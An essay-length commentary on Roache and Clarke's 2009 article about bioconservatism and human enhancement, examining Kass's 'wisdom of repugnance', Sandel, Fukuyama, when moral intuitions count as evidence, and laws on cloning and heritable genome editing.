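# Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke on bioconservatism and the "wisdom of repugnance"

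## Leon Kass's appeal to repugnance and the dispute over human enhancement

*Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and the Wisdom of Reflecting on Repugnance*, an article on the ethics of human enhancement by the philosophers Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke, appeared in the Monash Bioethics Review in March 2009. Its best-known target is the American physician and bioethicist Leon Kass's 1997 claim that the disgust people feel at some biotechnologies can express a wisdom they cannot fully articulate through reason. Roache and Clarke answer that the wisdom lies in reflecting on repugnance. They argue that people who feel disgust should look for the reasons behind it, and that others should take it seriously when sound arguments support it.

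By enhancement Roache and Clarke mean the use of medicine or technology to raise someone's physical or mental capacities beyond the normal level. A student with no attention disorder who takes Ritalin before an exam is trying to enhance herself, and they count cosmetic surgery as well. (They admit in a footnote that philosophers dispute whether any level of human functioning is "normal".)

Roache and Clarke sort the disputants into three camps. Bioconservatives hold that enhancement is intrinsically wrong, meaning wrong regardless of its consequences, and that governments should therefore ban or severely restrict it. Bioliberals hold that enhancement is neither intrinsically wrong nor unusually risky, and that the law should generally permit it. Biomoderates see no intrinsic wrong but would restrict particular enhancements because of their likely consequences. Transhumanists are bioliberals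 who also consider enhancement desirable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, hopes that brain-computer interfaces and new drugs will amplify intelligence and add to the range of human emotions.

Roache and Clarke think the debate between the first two camps has stalled over an intuition. Bioconservatives feel that there is something sacred in human nature, but bioliberals do not share this intuition and cannot see why they should defer to it. Roache and Clarke treat disgust as one kind or component of moral intuition, which is a moral judgment that comes to mind spontaneously, without conscious reasoning. They have no separate theory of disgust, and they use "disgust", "repugnance" and "revulsion" interchangeably.

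### Kass on cloning

Kass was writing about human cloning. In early 1997 scientists in Britain announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts to transfer the nucleus of an adult cell into an emptied egg. President Clinton barred federal money for research on human cloning and gave a national bioethics commission ninety days to report. Kass testified before the commission in March. He had opposed human cloning in print since 1967, when, as a young molecular biologist, he answered a newspaper column by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. On June 2 The New Republic printed his essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. The Valparaiso University Law Review later published an expanded version, Kass's *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). Roache and Clarke cite the magazine version, but the quotations here are from the 1998 text.

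Kass begins his section on repugnance with the words he says people most often use about human cloning: offensive, grotesque, revolting, repugnant, repulsive. He stresses how widely people share this reaction, including believers and atheists, intellectuals and people in the street, and even Ian Wilmut, who cloned Dolly the sheep. He then lists what repels them, such as large batches of look-alikes, a woman bearing a genetic copy of herself or of her dead father, and parents ordering an exact replacement for a child who died.

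Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them, though he adds that this is not always for the better. But in crucial cases he takes repugnance to be "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it." His examples are father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He asks whether anyone can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of these acts, and thinks that failing to give one plainly does not make the horror suspect. If anything, he thinks, we distrust someone who explains what is wrong with incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding.

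The acts on this list are not much alike. Most people can explain that rape and murder are wrong because they do terrible harm to someone who has not consented. It is harder to explain in those terms what is wrong with consensual incest or mutilating a corpse, so Kass's argument depends more on these cases. Still, his phrase is "fully adequate", and read strictly, he has a point, since nobody needs a complete moral theory to be sure that murder is wrong. The list shows that revulsion can be sound even when its justification is incomplete, but it gives no way of telling which revulsions are sound. Kass simply asserts that the revulsion at cloning is one of them: "Our repugnance at human cloning belongs in this category." He says people feel it because they immediately sense a violation of things they rightly hold dear, not merely because cloning is strange or new.

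McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, find Kass ambiguous about whether people already know what they hold dear or learn it through repugnance, but think he mostly means the latter. If people already know what is valuable, disgust only warns them of a threat to it, and they can defend it directly. But if they learn what is valuable through disgust, they have nothing independent to check that disgust against.

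Kass then says that people usually discuss cloning as a neutral technique, an exercise of reproductive rights, or a route to healthier and more gifted children. He thinks they miss the question of what cloning means, and his own answer is that it pollutes and perverts human begetting. He argues that horror is the only fitting response to perversion and, conversely, that "generalized horror and revulsion are prima facie evidence of foulness and violation." Prima facie evidence stands until someone rebuts it.

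The inference Kass marks with "conversely" has a gap. Infection normally causes fever, but fever is evidence of infection only because healthy people seldom have a fever. Likewise, widespread horror is good evidence of a violation only if people seldom feel it at harmless things. Kass has just granted that some old repugnances faded, but he does not say how many were mistakes. Roache and Clarke's first argument, about when an intuition deserves trust, starts from this difficulty.

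Kass moves from the evidential claim to the burden of argument. He places the obligation to give reasons "entirely" on those who would call humanity's widespread repugnances mere timidity or superstition, so if neither side gives reasons, cloning stays forbidden. Near the end of the essay, he applies this reasoning to the law. He allows that a legal ban on cloning might prove ineffective, or even a mistake, but says it would force cloning's proponents to show what great social or medical good only cloning can bring.

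He does not leave the matter there, and readers who know only the famous sentences can easily miss this. Repugnance "need not stand naked before the bar of reason", he writes, and he spends most of the next ten pages giving it clothes. He begins with sexual reproduction, which joins two family lines in a child whose genes nobody chose. His objections to cloning follow:

- The first attempts would be unethical experiments on a child who could not consent, with grave risks of deformity.
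- A clone would live with a genotype that someone had already lived out, and people would keep comparing the two. (Defenders of cloning insist on the donor's consent, Kass points out, which would be odd if genes had nothing to do with identity.)
- Kinship would become confused: a girl cloned from her mother would also be her mother's twin.
- Begetting would turn into manufacture, and commerce would put a price on the product.
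- Parents would exercise a kind of despotism, because they would have chosen a known blueprint and would expect the child to follow it.

These are ordinary arguments, and an opponent can answer them one at a time. The risk of deformity depends on the state of the technique, and the comparison with an earlier life depends on how parents behave. In ISI's *Leon Kass*, a later, undated interview with students of the conservative Intercollegiate Studies Institute, Kass said that repugnances may sometimes mislead, so he tries to give reasons for thinking them more than prejudice, and that not everything that repels people passes this test. This position is much closer to Roache and Clarke's than the 1997 slogan is.

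In the same interview he says that "as pain is to the body, so repugnance is to the soul". He had used the line in a 2013 interview about the trial of the abortion doctor Kermit Gosnell, which the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *When Leon Kass Speaks We Should Listen* (2013) quotes. The comparison is apt, but it also limits his claim, because people often have good reason to put up with pain. Kass accepts that the same is true of repugnance. McConnell and Kennett quote his remark, from a 2002 book, that surgery requires overcoming repugnance at cutting into a whole body, and that we rightly do so to save that body from something worse. They ask how he would distinguish cases like surgery, where reason overrules disgust, from cases like cloning, where it apparently does not.

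### From cloning to enhancement

Enhancement was a minor topic in Kass's cloning essay. He had no objection in principle to gene therapy, since it heals, but he warned that blurring the line between health and enhancement "opens the door to all future eugenic designs". By 2003 he was chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, and enhancement had become his focus. In January he gave the Council a discussion paper, *Beyond Therapy* (2003). That spring he published "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" in the first issue of the journal *The New Atlantis*. In that essay, Kass (2003) asks what could be wrong with using biotechnology to stay young and feel content.

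Kass now finds the distinction between therapy and enhancement too weak to settle moral questions. It is unclear, for example, whether growth hormone is therapy for a boy with a genetic disorder but something else for a boy who is merely short and unhappy about it. He also considers the objections Americans tend to raise first, which are safety, unfair advantage, unequal access and social pressure. He says these are all real concerns, and that pressure to conform is a serious one, but he expects the unease to remain even if a drug is safe, available to all and freely chosen.

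Kass appeals to repugnance again here, but more tentatively. He writes that people are probably repelled by drugs that erase memories, by seventy-year-olds bearing children, and by a computer hookup that would download the Oxford English Dictionary into someone's head. He admits that such repugnances "are hard to translate into sound moral arguments." Roache and Clarke quote that admission as a sign that bioconservatives cannot say what is wrong with enhancement. A few lines later Kass asks, "But is there wisdom in this repugnance?", and he spends the rest of the essay trying to answer.

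Kass objects partly to the means of enhancement. Someone who masters a fear by facing frightening things can see how her effort produced the result. A drug changes her without her understanding or taking part, so he thinks the change is not fully hers. "A drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage," he writes. He allows exceptions, however. For example, he does not consider a pill that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand to be cheating, because the skill is still the surgeon's own. Kass also objects to the ends of enhancement. If nobody aged, he argues, the old would have little reason to make way for the young, and people who always had more time might stop taking the present seriously. A person whom pills had freed from all guilt and grief would have lost fitting responses to a troubling world.

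One can doubt every step of this argument. Kass notices that coffee also works on people without their understanding how. He replies that we drink it in social settings that give it a meaning, but that would also be true of many drugs. Still, he does give an argument, and he names the things he wants to protect, including natural procreation, finitude and the human life cycle. Roache and Clarke's complaint that he makes little attempt to say what is special about being human is too harsh on this essay.

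Kass does not repeat his claim about the burden of argument in 2003, when it would have been harder to defend. In 1997 he could point to polls that showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people, but Roache and Clarke doubt that there is any such general unease about enhancement. They cite cosmetic procedures in the United Kingdom, which rose from 16,367 in 2004 to 22,041 in 2005. These figures show only that some people welcome one mild kind of enhancement, and a person can buy a facelift and still recoil from a memory-erasing drug. Even so, if revulsion is evidence because it is general, Kass needs to show that it is general in each new case.

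### Sandel's giftedness and Fukuyama's Factor X

The paper's second target is the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel. According to The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, his view began as a paper for Kass's Council, grew into a magazine essay and then became a short book. In the essay, *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) objects to a "drive to mastery" that loses sight of the "giftedness" of life, the fact that our talents are not wholly our own doing. He sets aside the complaints that enhancement is unfair or that it robs children of autonomy, since no child chooses her own genes in any case. He thinks parents learn humility by accepting a child as she comes, which they would not learn by designing one. He also has a political worry, that successful people who regard their talents as luck have a reason to share with the less lucky, and that this reason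 weakens once talent becomes something people choose.

Roache and Clarke object that Sandel never shows why we should see our traits as gifts rather than as the arbitrary results of a genetic lottery. They also write that Kass endorses Sandel's view, which is partly true. Kass agrees with Sandel's criticism of the desire for mastery but notes that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria. He says we cannot tell from gratitude alone which gifts to keep and which to fight.

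Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, raises a different fear in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*, that biotechnology will make us lose our humanity. In passages that Roache and Clarke quote, he argues that if everything accidental about a person were removed, an essential quality would remain that earns a minimum of respect. He calls this quality Factor X. He concedes that there is no simple answer to what it is, but describes it as reason, language, moral choice, emotion and other traits combined in a human whole, not reducible to any one of them. A reviewer in The Christian Century thought the list was thin and objected that it left out faith, hope and love. A more practical problem for the enhancement debate is that Fukuyama still has to say which changes to which traits would destroy Factor X, and improving memory would not obviously do so.

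None of these writers exactly fits the definition of a bioconservative. Kass wanted a law against cloning, but "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" doesn't propose one against enhancement, and neither does Sandel's essay. Sandel's worry about solidarity is also about consequences, which are what concern a biomoderate. Fukuyama comes closer on policy because he wanted government institutions to evaluate biotechnology, as a reviewer noted in CBHD's *A Review of the Book Our Posthuman Future* (2003). Roache and Clarke nonetheless describe bioconservatives as people who propose a ban on enhancement, and their argument about who must give reasons relies on that description.

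## When a moral intuition counts as evidence, according to Roache and Clarke

Roache and Clarke argue that moral intuitions are generally reliable in the right circumstances, but that enhancement is probably not one of those circumstances. They make this argument against Kass's claim that widespread repugnance is evidence of wrongdoing.

### Intuition and disgust

Roache and Clarke use the philosopher Neil Levy's definition of intuitions as "spontaneous intellectual seemings". A seeming is the way something strikes a person, whether or not she ends up believing it. A stick half in water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and an act can seem wrong to someone who has no argument against it. Intuitions may owe a lot to past reflection. If a doctor has thought for years about lying to patients, and a particular lie now strikes her as wrong before she has considered it, that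 is still an intuition.

Most people would call disgust a feeling, so the word "intellectual" seems not to fit it. To connect the two, Roache and Clarke turn to the conservative philosopher John Kekes, who thinks an intuition has cognitive, emotive and volitional elements. Someone who sees an old lady stumble, for example, believes that she needs help, feels alarm for her and wants to step in. Kekes thinks decent people feel disgust when they see a gross violation of their most basic moral conventions. He adds that this disgust includes a fear that if somebody can do such a thing, perhaps no limit will hold. This fear is typically conservative, because conservatives tend to see a society as an organic whole in which damage to one part can spread unpredictably to others.

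According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, most philosophers who treat intuitions as seemings call them intellectual, but Antti Kauppinen thinks an emotion can itself be a moral seeming, as when indignation presents an act as unjust. On either view, a seeming gives someone a reason to believe what seems true, though later evidence can defeat that reason. Roache and Clarke do not need to settle this dispute, because their argument depends on how well disgust indicates wrongness, whatever kind of mental state it is.

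### Between Kass and Singer

Roache and Clarke read Kass as holding that, in at least some cases, we should follow intuition over reason when the two conflict. They place the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer at the other extreme, saying that he urges us to reject moral intuitions completely.

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) notes that most people would throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. He accepts the psychologist Joshua Greene's explanation that the thought of pushing someone arouses a much stronger emotion than the thought of throwing a switch. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could only attack each other at close range, so they evolved an aversion to that kind of violence but not to killing someone by throwing a switch. Singer thinks it does not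 matter morally whether a way of killing existed a million years ago. He concludes that the two cases do not differ morally and that we should push the stranger.

Psychologists regard intuitions as information that passes from non-conscious parts of the mind into consciousness, so Roache and Clarke find it odd that Singer refuses to treat them as data about what we ought to do. This reply misses his point, because Singer can agree that intuitions carry information and still doubt that it is information about right and wrong. An aversion to pushing strangers, for example, may be strong evidence of how our ancestors lived without being evidence of what we should do on the footbridge.

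Roache and Clarke have a stronger argument when they say that we may be unable to form any moral beliefs without relying on intuition somewhere. Singer partly agrees, granting that even utilitarianism must rest on a fundamental intuition about what is good. He also accepts what he calls rational intuitions, such as the belief that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He wants to separate intuitions with a rational basis from those that come from evolution and culture, though he admits that it is hard even to say what a rational basis would be.

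Roache and Clarke favor a compromise, John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. If someone who believes that lying is always wrong imagines a murderer asking where his intended victim is hiding, she may qualify the principle or reject her judgment about the case. In the "wide" version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields, including psychological theories about where her judgments came from. Rawls admits only considered judgments, which excludes those people make when frightened or upset. That would rule out a verdict someone reached while sick with disgust, but not Kass's settled conviction about cloning.

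Singer has no objection to a form of reflective equilibrium wide enough to let us discard all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it is "close to vacuous". In a reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon says the method still rules out deciding in advance that any class of judgments is justified or that any class of considered judgments should be excluded. With his 1997 slogan, Kass comes close to declaring certain repugnances justified in advance, and Singer comes close to excluding in advance the intuitions that evolution explains. Sandberg (2011) also defends reflective equilibrium against Singer, partly by examining the method Singer uses in *Practical Ethics*.

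Kass had complained that analytic philosophers took over bioethics and were content to analyze arguments. Roache and Clarke cite a famous paper, Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), to show that these philosophers do rely on intuitions. Thomson grants for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person with a right to life. She then asks you to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who has a fatal kidney ailment. Only you have the right blood type, so a society of music lovers has kidnapped you to have your kidneys clean his blood. If you unplug yourself before nine months are up, he will die.

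Thomson says it would be kind to stay, but asks whether you have to. She extends the nine months to nine years, and then to the rest of your life. She expects you to find the demand that you stay for life outrageous, although Roache and Clarke apply the word to the nine-month version. Your outrage suggests that something is wrong with the argument that a right to life always outweighs a right to decide what happens in and to your own body. Thomson is using an intuition to defeat a plausible argument, much as Kass would like to do, but she goes on to explain the intuition. She argues that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body, and a reader who felt no outrage can still assess that claim.

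### The warning signs

If intuitions are useful but fallible, people need some way to spot the misleading ones. Roache and Clarke suggest being suspicious of an intuitive judgment when

- it is obviously false,
- it is inconsistent,
- it is hard to articulate or defend,
- it is at odds with one's fundamental beliefs, or
- it concerns something far from everyday moral life (a sign they take from Kekes).

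Roache and Clarke present these signs as clues, so an intuition can show one of them and still be right. Thomson's violinist case is far from everyday life, but they would presumably say that it tests a familiar conviction, that nobody may use another person's body without consent. Obvious falsity is of little use as a sign, because people don't need a sign to reject a judgment that everyone can see is false, and in a real dispute the two sides find different things obvious.

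The list resembles an earlier one by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted an apparently self-evident proposition to be clear, survive careful reflection, be consistent with other such propositions, and not be generally denied, at least by experts. Roache and Clarke leave disagreement off their list but rely on it later. They cite Kekes, who follows the philosopher W. D. Ross in holding that an intuition makes only a prima facie case and that when intuitions conflict, we must rely on reflection instead. Kekes is a conservative, so they expect mainstream conservatives to accept that the disputed intuitions about enhancement need examination.

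Roache and Clarke's example of a misleading intuition is incest, which was also one of Kass's examples of sound repugnance. They suggest that people judge incest wrong because of a heuristic, a mental shortcut, that keeps them from having inbred children. People still judge it wrong when two adults consent and cannot conceive a child, even though the heuristic no longer serves its purpose in that case.

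But this explanation covers only where the intuition came from. To show that it misleads us about the childless couple, we would also have to assume that inbreeding was the only thing wrong with incest, which Kass denies. He could say that sex between close relatives corrupts a family relationship whether or not a child results. Parental love presumably also evolved because it helped children survive, yet few people think a parent's love for an adopted child is misguided. The incest example makes it plausible that an intuition can persist when it no longer serves its function, but it does not establish that this intuition is false.

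Roache and Clarke find nearly every sign present in the case of enhancement. Bioliberals accuse bioconservatives of drawing conclusions that are obviously false, inconsistent and contrary to more fundamental principles. Kass and Sandel both say that the unease is hard to put into words. Both sides would agree that enhancement is not an everyday moral situation.

### Fear of a Brave New World

Roache and Clarke also offer a psychological explanation of popular aversion to enhancement. Many people fear that enhancement will lead to a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, and two heuristics may make that outcome seem more likely than it is.

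One is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Huxley's title comes to mind easily. Roache and Clarke got about 21.3 million hits when they searched for it on Google on June 28, 2007. Few people had heard of the World Transhumanist Association's alternative, in which enhanced and unenhanced people live in harmony, so Roache and Clarke expect most people to picture the dystopia and judge it the more likely future. They add in a footnote that if the happier picture became better known, estimates of the risk should change.

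The Google count is weak evidence. "Brave new world" is a stock phrase that journalists attach to almost anything new. The number of pages containing it does not show what people picture when asked about memory drugs, and Roache and Clarke did not ask anyone. Still, Fukuyama begins *Our Posthuman Future* with a discussion of the novel *Brave New World*, and Kass refers to it in 2003, so the novel clearly had some influence on the debate.

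The other is the affect heuristic, by which people let their liking or dislike of an outcome shape their estimate of its risk. Huxley's world is extremely undesirable, so Roache and Clarke expect dread of it to raise people's estimates of its likelihood. They concede in a footnote that these estimates also depend on other things, such as whether an activity is voluntary, controllable and familiar. Dislike does not always raise estimates. Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, point out that people underestimate their risk of becoming a victim of crime or getting lung cancer from smoking, though both are very unwelcome.

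Roache and Clarke want people to examine their intuitions about enhancement instead of simply obeying or discarding them, which is what they mean by their slogan "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance". They doubt that bias is pervasive enough to justify ignoring these intuitions, and they think people may be able to learn to correct for it.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up, and the paper contains no such calculation. Suppose someone considers 100 acts, 20 of which are wrong. Before she consults her feelings, she should give each act a 20% chance of being wrong. She feels disgust at 18 of the 20 wrong acts (90%) and 8 of the 80 acceptable ones (10%), so she is nine times as likely to feel disgust at a wrong act as at an acceptable one. Of the 26 acts that disgust her, 18 are wrong, so feeling disgust at an act should raise her estimate of the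 chance that it is wrong from 20% to about 69%.

Now suppose the acts involve unfamiliar technology, and she feels disgust at 18 of the 20 wrong ones but also at 48 of the 80 acceptable ones. She is now only 1.5 times as likely to feel disgust at a wrong act as at an acceptable one. Of the 66 acts that disgust her, 18 are wrong, so her disgust at an act should raise her confidence that it is wrong only from 20% to about 27%. The disgust may be just as strong as before, and she may be unable to tell the two situations apart by how it feels.

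Even the weaker disgust is evidence. It would count for nothing only if she felt it equally often at wrong and acceptable acts. Kass could add that millions of people feel it, but this strengthens the evidence only to the extent that their reactions are independent. If everyone is recoiling from the same novel, a million reactions may be little stronger evidence than one. Nobody knows how the rates of disgust at wrong and acceptable enhancements compare, because measuring them would require already knowing which enhancements are wrong.

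### Problems with the argument

The two heuristics distort estimates of likelihood, but the intuition in dispute is that enhancement is wrong whatever its consequences. Someone could learn that she had greatly overestimated the chance of Huxley's dystopia and still think enhancement wrong in itself. The best reply draws on Kekes. If moral disgust includes a fear that no limits will remain, then it is partly a prediction, and anything that makes that outcome seem more likely may strengthen the disgust. This would explain some of the popular aversion to enhancement, but not a considered belief that enhancement is intrinsically wrong, which is the view Roache and Clarke set out to examine.

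Other biases would suit their purpose better. Caviola and colleagues discuss a preference for the current state of affairs and a tendency to think that natural things are good. In one experiment they cite, university students were more likely to call artificial cognitive enhancers morally wrong than herbal ones. Caviola and colleagues also recommend the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose a bias towards the status quo. Anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad should ask whether lowering it would be good. If they think it wouldn't, they must believe that the present level is at least a local optimum, and they should give a reason for believing this.

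Sandel can answer this test because he objects to the drive to mastery, and he could object equally to engineering people to be less intelligent. Caviola and colleagues accept that preferring the status quo is not irrational for someone who, on reflection, values it for its own sake. They doubt that many people do, but a bioconservative might. They also say that biases alone cannot make any objection to enhancement unsound.

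Treating inarticulacy as a warning sign assumes that Kass is wrong to think there is wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. In *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, Yuval Levin similarly observes that people generally do not spell out a taboo's rationale in detail. Roache and Clarke could give a good answer, though they do not. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and her colleagues rightly listen, because events have confirmed or corrected many of her earlier hunches. McConnell and Kennett also argue that intuitions get their authority from long-term reflective training. Inarticulacy is a warning sign mainly where there is no such track record, and nobody has one for new kinds of enhancement. This answer rightly casts no doubt on Kass's revulsion at murder.

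Roache and Clarke also rely on one side's testimony. Their evidence that bioconservative views are false and inconsistent is that bioliberals often say so, and the works they cite include an article that Roache wrote with Bostrom. Roache later criticized her own side in *Enhancing Conservatism*, where she and Savulescu say that bioliberals are often dismissive of conservative values and as a result understand bioconservative opposition poorly. The charge of inconsistency could still be right, whoever makes it, but Roache and Clarke need to demonstrate it, and their examples are not decisive. They quote Bostrom's remark that human nature is also a source of disease, murder and racism. That is a problem for anyone who reveres everything about human nature, but Kass does not, and he noted himself that nature's gifts include smallpox.

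Finally, unfamiliarity weakens intuitions on both sides. If people cannot trust their revulsion at a drug that erases memories, it is unclear why they should trust their sense that a much better memory would improve their lives. Caviola and colleagues note that people may underestimate the side effects of enhancers, and that those who already take them have a motive to believe whatever justifies the habit. They find more biases against cognitive enhancement than in favor of it, but the number of biases does not measure their strength, and some on the list overlap. Roache and Clarke can accept all this, since they ask people to examine contested intuitions and never say that only conservatives have them. But their first argument then no longer favors the bioliberals. If both sides' intuitions about enhancement are unreliable, the outcome may depend on which side has to give reasons.

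## Why Roache and Clarke say bioconservatives must give reasons

Kass thinks the people who would permit human cloning must give reasons, while Roache and Clarke think the people who would ban enhancement must. Suppose someone invents a safe drug that greatly improves memory, most people find it repugnant, and neither side gives any reasons. By the rule Kass applied to cloning in 1997, the law should forbid the drug. Roache and Clarke would expect a liberal society to let adults take it. Set out in steps, their argument is:

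1. The debate has stalled because bioconservatives will not analyze their feeling that human nature is sacred.
2. People in most Western societies expect the state to stop a mentally sound adult from doing something only for compelling reasons, which usually involve significant harm to others.
3. Damage to human nature is not obviously a significant harm to others, so the law will generally permit enhancement unless someone makes a strong case against it.
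4. As people get used to enhancement, their repugnance at it will fade.
5. Nobody can do much to shape policy in a liberal society without taking part in public debate.
6. Bioconservatives who do not argue will therefore lose by default.

Roache and Clarke illustrate the stalemate with a 2005 television interview that the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham describe. The comedian Jon Stewart tried to persuade Senator Rick Santorum that banning gay marriage was unjust, and gave up when he saw that neither could persuade the other. Haidt and Graham think the two men had different intuitions. For the step about harm, Roache and Clarke contrast drunk driving, which endangers other people, with homosexuality, which does not. They take the growing number of Western countries that recognized same-sex partnerships as a sign that people no longer accept laws against conduct that hurts nobody.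 They predict that bioconservatives who stay out of the debate will become an isolated minority like the Amish.

Most of these steps describe how people in liberal societies think and behave, so the conclusion is mostly strategic advice on how bioconservatives can keep some influence. It does not show that enhancement is right or that a ban would be unjust. Kass could accept much of it with regret. He himself quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov saying that man gets used to everything.

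Liberal societies also ban harmless conduct more often than the argument suggests. British law forbids sex between adult siblings even when both consent, and many countries punish people who mutilate corpses. Both acts resemble items on Kass's list of sound repugnances. New drugs are also prohibited by default, since a company may not sell one until a regulator approves it. Roache and Clarke could reply that regulators ask whether a drug is safe and effective, not whether it offends human nature.

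Roache and Clarke add in a footnote that people may rely on an intuition until someone challenges it, and then they must support it with more basic moral beliefs and values. This rule about evidence applies to both sides, so only the political default favors bioliberals.

### Levin on defending a taboo

Roache and Clarke draw on Yuval Levin's essay in The New Atlantis, "The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics". Levin gives three reasons why a democracy should not base policy on unspoken moral feelings alone. "Repugnance fades with habit," he writes. The feelings may also be unjust, as when interracial marriage disgusted many white Americans. Finally, people who share a repugnance still have to argue about exactly what the law should forbid.

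Yet Levin thinks that arguing for a taboo damages it. A taboo has authority because people treat it as beyond discussion. Anyone who defends it in public has to state premises, and once critics attack those premises, a shared revulsion becomes one more controversy on which reasonable people differ. Levin's main example is cloning children, which he says over 90% of Americans opposed before anyone had seriously argued about it. Opponents of cloning then offered arguments about safety, family and identity, and critics could find fault with each. When the Raelians, a religious movement, claimed in December 2002 to have cloned a child, some commentators defended cloning by rebutting the arguments against it and ignored the revulsion behind them.

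Levin still concludes that conservatives need "more and better argument", because a democracy is right not to turn inarticulate feelings into law. Roache and Clarke agree, and take this to mean that bioconservatives should look for a reflective equilibrium of their own. But they do little to answer Levin's worry that defending a taboo weakens it. If he is right, bioconservatives may lose whether or not they argue. Roache and Clarke say only that arguing is more realistic than expecting others to treat an intuition they don't share as sacrosanct.

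Roache and Clarke think bioconservatives could argue from values their opponents already hold. Kekes had observed that both sides do this in American disputes over abortion, homosexuality and the family, appealing to privacy or the value of life, for example. Roache and Clarke doubt that such arguments would win a ban on all enhancement, but think they could influence the rules for particular technologies.

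### Whether bioconservatives refuse to argue

Roache and Clarke have some evidence that bioconservatives avoid analysis. Sandel considers the objection that a gift needs a giver. He replies that people speak of an athlete's gift without assuming it comes from God, but says he cannot resolve the deeper question and moves on. Fukuyama condemns the "legions of bioethicists and casual academic Darwinians" who deny that human beings are special, and appeals to Factor X.

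In these passages, Sandel and Fukuyama stop at a premise they cannot prove, which is different from refusing to argue. Kass gave pages of reasons against cloning, and Sandel argued from humility and solidarity. Roache and Clarke concede that bioconservative opposition "does not consist solely of appeals to intuition". The New Atlantis' *Why Conservatives Care About Biotechnology* also describes conservative concerns, including that biotechnology threatens traditional morality and affects how people understand themselves.

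Ordinary opponents of cloning could give reasons too, though some may have thought of them only when a pollster asked. In a February 2001 Time/CNN poll that Gallup summarizes, about a third of those who thought human cloning was a bad idea cited their religious beliefs. Another 22% said it would interfere with individuality, 22% feared that people would use it for questionable purposes, and 14% called the technology very dangerous.

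The criticism is fairer in a weaker form. Bioconservatives do give reasons, but many of these persuade only people who already share their view of human nature. That would still put bioconservatives at a disadvantage in public debate and give them reason to look for premises their opponents share.

### Laws against enhancement and cloning

Roache and Clarke support their forecast with existing restrictions. Doctors prescribe Ritalin, modafinil and Prozac to treat disorders but not to improve healthy people's thinking or mood, and professional sport bans performance-enhancing drugs. Roache and Clarke attribute these restrictions to concerns about health, regulation and fairness. They know of no enhancement that is restricted because of its effect on human nature.

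They overlooked the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on medicine and human rights that was already twelve years old. It comes from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, and it binds the countries that ratify it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS at the Oviedo Convention's 20th Anniversary* quotes Article 13, which allows interventions in the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes" and only if they do not aim to change the genes of descendants. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the article prohibits any attempt to modify genetic characteristics unrelated to disease. A healthy adult therefore could not have gene therapy simply to build more muscle, even if her children could never inherit the change.

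The drafters also explain their motives. They warn that misuse of genetics may endanger "not only the individual but the species itself". Their ultimate fear is that someone will deliberately produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics. Roache and Clarke could reply that this is a fear of bad consequences, which would make the drafters biomoderates. But the drafters prohibited all genetic enhancements without asking which are dangerous. They did so partly out of concern for the species, and this is close to what Fukuyama wanted. Roache and Clarke's claim is easier to defend for Britain and the United States, the two societies they discuss most, because neither was a party to the convention.

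Bans on reproductive cloning are less direct evidence, because cloning is not enhancement as Roache and Clarke define it, and the danger to the child would justify a ban for now. A 1998 protocol to the convention prohibits creating genetically identical human beings, and its preamble describes the practice as contrary to human dignity. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. The European governments that adopted the protocol appealed openly to dignity, which Roache and Clarke expected to carry little weight unless someone could connect it to harm.

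Most countries also forbid heritable genome editing, which changes the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that future children inherit the change. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant policies and 75 of those prohibited it. Seventy of the 75 ban it outright and five allow possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. The legal scholar Gary Marchant found no country that allows it, according to a summary of his work in The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024).

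Governments have mostly held to this position. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited twins. China then changed its law, and He spent three years in prison (Foong 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The Council of Europe re-examined Article 13 and decided in 2021 not to change it. The Council's *Genome editing technologies* describes the article as a response to concerns about "genetic enhancement or germline genetic engineering". In a report by Schennach (2023), a committee of the Council's parliamentary assembly unanimously backed a total ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos.

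The United States blocks heritable editing through a clause in its annual spending bill that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials with genetically modified embryos. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) traces the clause to fiscal 2016 and reports that a House committee voted in 2019 to restore it. The bill for fiscal 2027 contains it again, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

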